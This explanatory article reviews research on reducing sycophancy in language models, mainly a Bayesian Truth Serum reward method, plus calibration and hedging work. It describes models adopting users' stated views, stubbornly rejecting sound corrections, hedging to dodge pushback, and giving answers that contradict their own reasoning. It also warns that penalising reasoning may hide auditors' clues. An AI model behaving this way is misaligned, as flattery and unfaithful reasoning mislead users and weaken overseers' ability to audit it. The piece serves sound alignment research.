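Suppose the user says a true statement is false. All the replies predict that 60% of replies will call the statement true, but 75% do. A reply of "true" scores ln(0.75/0.60), about +0.22, and a reply of "false" scores ln(0.25/0.40), about −0.47. Every reply has the same prediction score, so "true" has the higher total score.

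The method should discourage sycophancy because the model learns to predict how often its replies follow the user. Agreement with the user is then no longer surprising, so it earns no extra reward. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a large enough group, always repeating the user's view earns less reward on average than answering honestly.

For SmolLM3-3B, training reduced the share of answers that changed when the prompt included the user's opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% with the opinion present and fell by two points without it. But on the same questions under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 changed their answers 1 to 3 percentage points more often after training. Qwen3 had little room to improve, since it changed only 10% of its answers before training. In five-turn dialogues, all five models tested held their position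 for longer on average, though the increase was statistically significant for only three.

It is also unclear why the method works. Training only on the accuracy of the predictions reduced sycophancy nearly as much, which the theory does not explain. A related scoring method with stronger theoretical guarantees for small groups did not significantly reduce sycophancy, while one with weaker guarantees worked about as well as the original. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the benefit comes from giving rarer answers a higher reward. They trained each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

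Developers who have the right answers can use methods that need less compute. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer cut the rate to 1% with about one eightieth of the compute. Rewarding right answers in the same set-up cut it to 5%.

Unlike scoring rules, the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards what the model tends to believe instead of what is correct. This brings it closer to the aim of having a model report its own view, but it can also reward a shared misconception. It has not yet been tested on hedging, because the replies had to be "true" or "false" and the percentage they gave was a prediction of other people's answers. A model could stop adopting the user's view and still describe its own too tentatively.

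### When firmness protects mistakes

A developer who looks only at how often a model changes its answers can end up choosing a worse model. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model began giving the same answer to almost every question. On the prompt used in training, its rate of changed answers fell by 24 points, compared with 19 points under the full method. But its accuracy when the user's opinion was present fell by 25 points.

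Their dialogue tests have a milder version of the same problem. In the debate portion, a model succeeds by repeating its first answer, whether or not it was right. Other portions have correct answers, so the researchers recommend reading the results together.

A model that holds too firmly to its answers can end up with fewer of them right. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 answers right, and users dispute all 100, offering sound corrections for the 20 mistakes. If the model never changes an answer, it finishes with 80 right. If it gives up 5% of its right answers and accepts 60% of the corrections, it finishes with 80 − 4 + 12 = 88. Training dialogues should therefore include both justified and unjustified objections, and the reward should depend on whether the final answer is right.

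### From single questions to dialogue

A model that is well calibrated on single questions may not stay well calibrated when the user replies. Tan and colleagues and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues both trained and tested their models on isolated questions, so $p$ there is the chance that an answer is right given the question alone. An objection can change that probability, and the training never rewarded the model for adjusting to it. Zhang and colleagues developed MTCal because they found that calibration error jumped after persuasion, which suggests that this is a real concern, although the models they tested had not been trained for calibration in this way.

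Even a change of prompt can undo the benefits of training. One of Mytsyk and colleagues' comparison methods adjusts only the parts of the network most responsible for sycophancy. It worked well under the prompt used in training, but under a prompt that also asked for a prediction, the model's accuracy fell by 12 points with the user's opinion present and 15 points without it. Other training has generalized better. After LACIE training on ordinary trivia, Mistral-7B's truthfulness score on questions about common misconceptions rose from 0.27 to 0.55, although its answers became somewhat less informative.

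Developers could train the model in conversations with simulated users and apply a scoring rule to its stated confidence at every turn. The model would then learn to lower its confidence when an objection is justified and maintain it when the objection is unfounded. The simulated users would need to raise a realistic mix of justified and unfounded objections, because a model trained with users who are always right would learn to trust every objection.

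A model that has learned to state "90%" when asked for a number may still write "I think it was 1903" when nobody asks for one. Yeh and colleagues rewrite the model's replies instead of retraining it. Their method estimates the confidence in a reply, corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, and finds hedges that readers would take to express roughly that level of confidence. Another model then rewrites the reply with those hedges. On questions like those used for the correction, this improved calibration by up to 58%.

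This approach could remove hedging that anticipates pushback, but only if the confidence estimate comes from the right source. The estimate can be based on the wording of the reply, the probability of its words, or agreement across repeated samples. An estimate based on wording would include the hedging, so a single correction fitted to all users would raise confidence too much for friendly users and too little for argumentative ones. Word probabilities and repeated samples are safer, provided they don't shift with the user's tone.

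### Training the words without changing the behaviour

Rewarding a model for the confidence it states can change what it writes without changing why it wrote that way. If developers penalise phrases such as "I may be wrong" in replies to argumentative users, the model might become more candid, or it might switch to vague answers such as "in the early twentieth century", which contain no hedge but are just as hard to dispute. If the penalty also applies to the model's reasoning, the model may keep softening its answers but stop writing thoughts such as "this user may push back", which are among the best clues auditors have.

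Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may explore ideas freely while it reasons, but its visible reasoning should reflect what drives its final answer. Not all models meet this standard. In the replies that Mytsyk and colleagues examined, the model often reasoned to one conclusion and then gave the opposite answer.

A model could learn to report its confidence accurately in the format used for training and still hedge in an ordinary argument. Developers can check for this by leaving some measures of confidence out of training. If they reward a model for stating accurate confidence numbers, for example, they can test whether its unprompted wording, its bets and its willingness to abstain have changed to match. They should run these tests with users who seem likely to object as well as with friendly ones.
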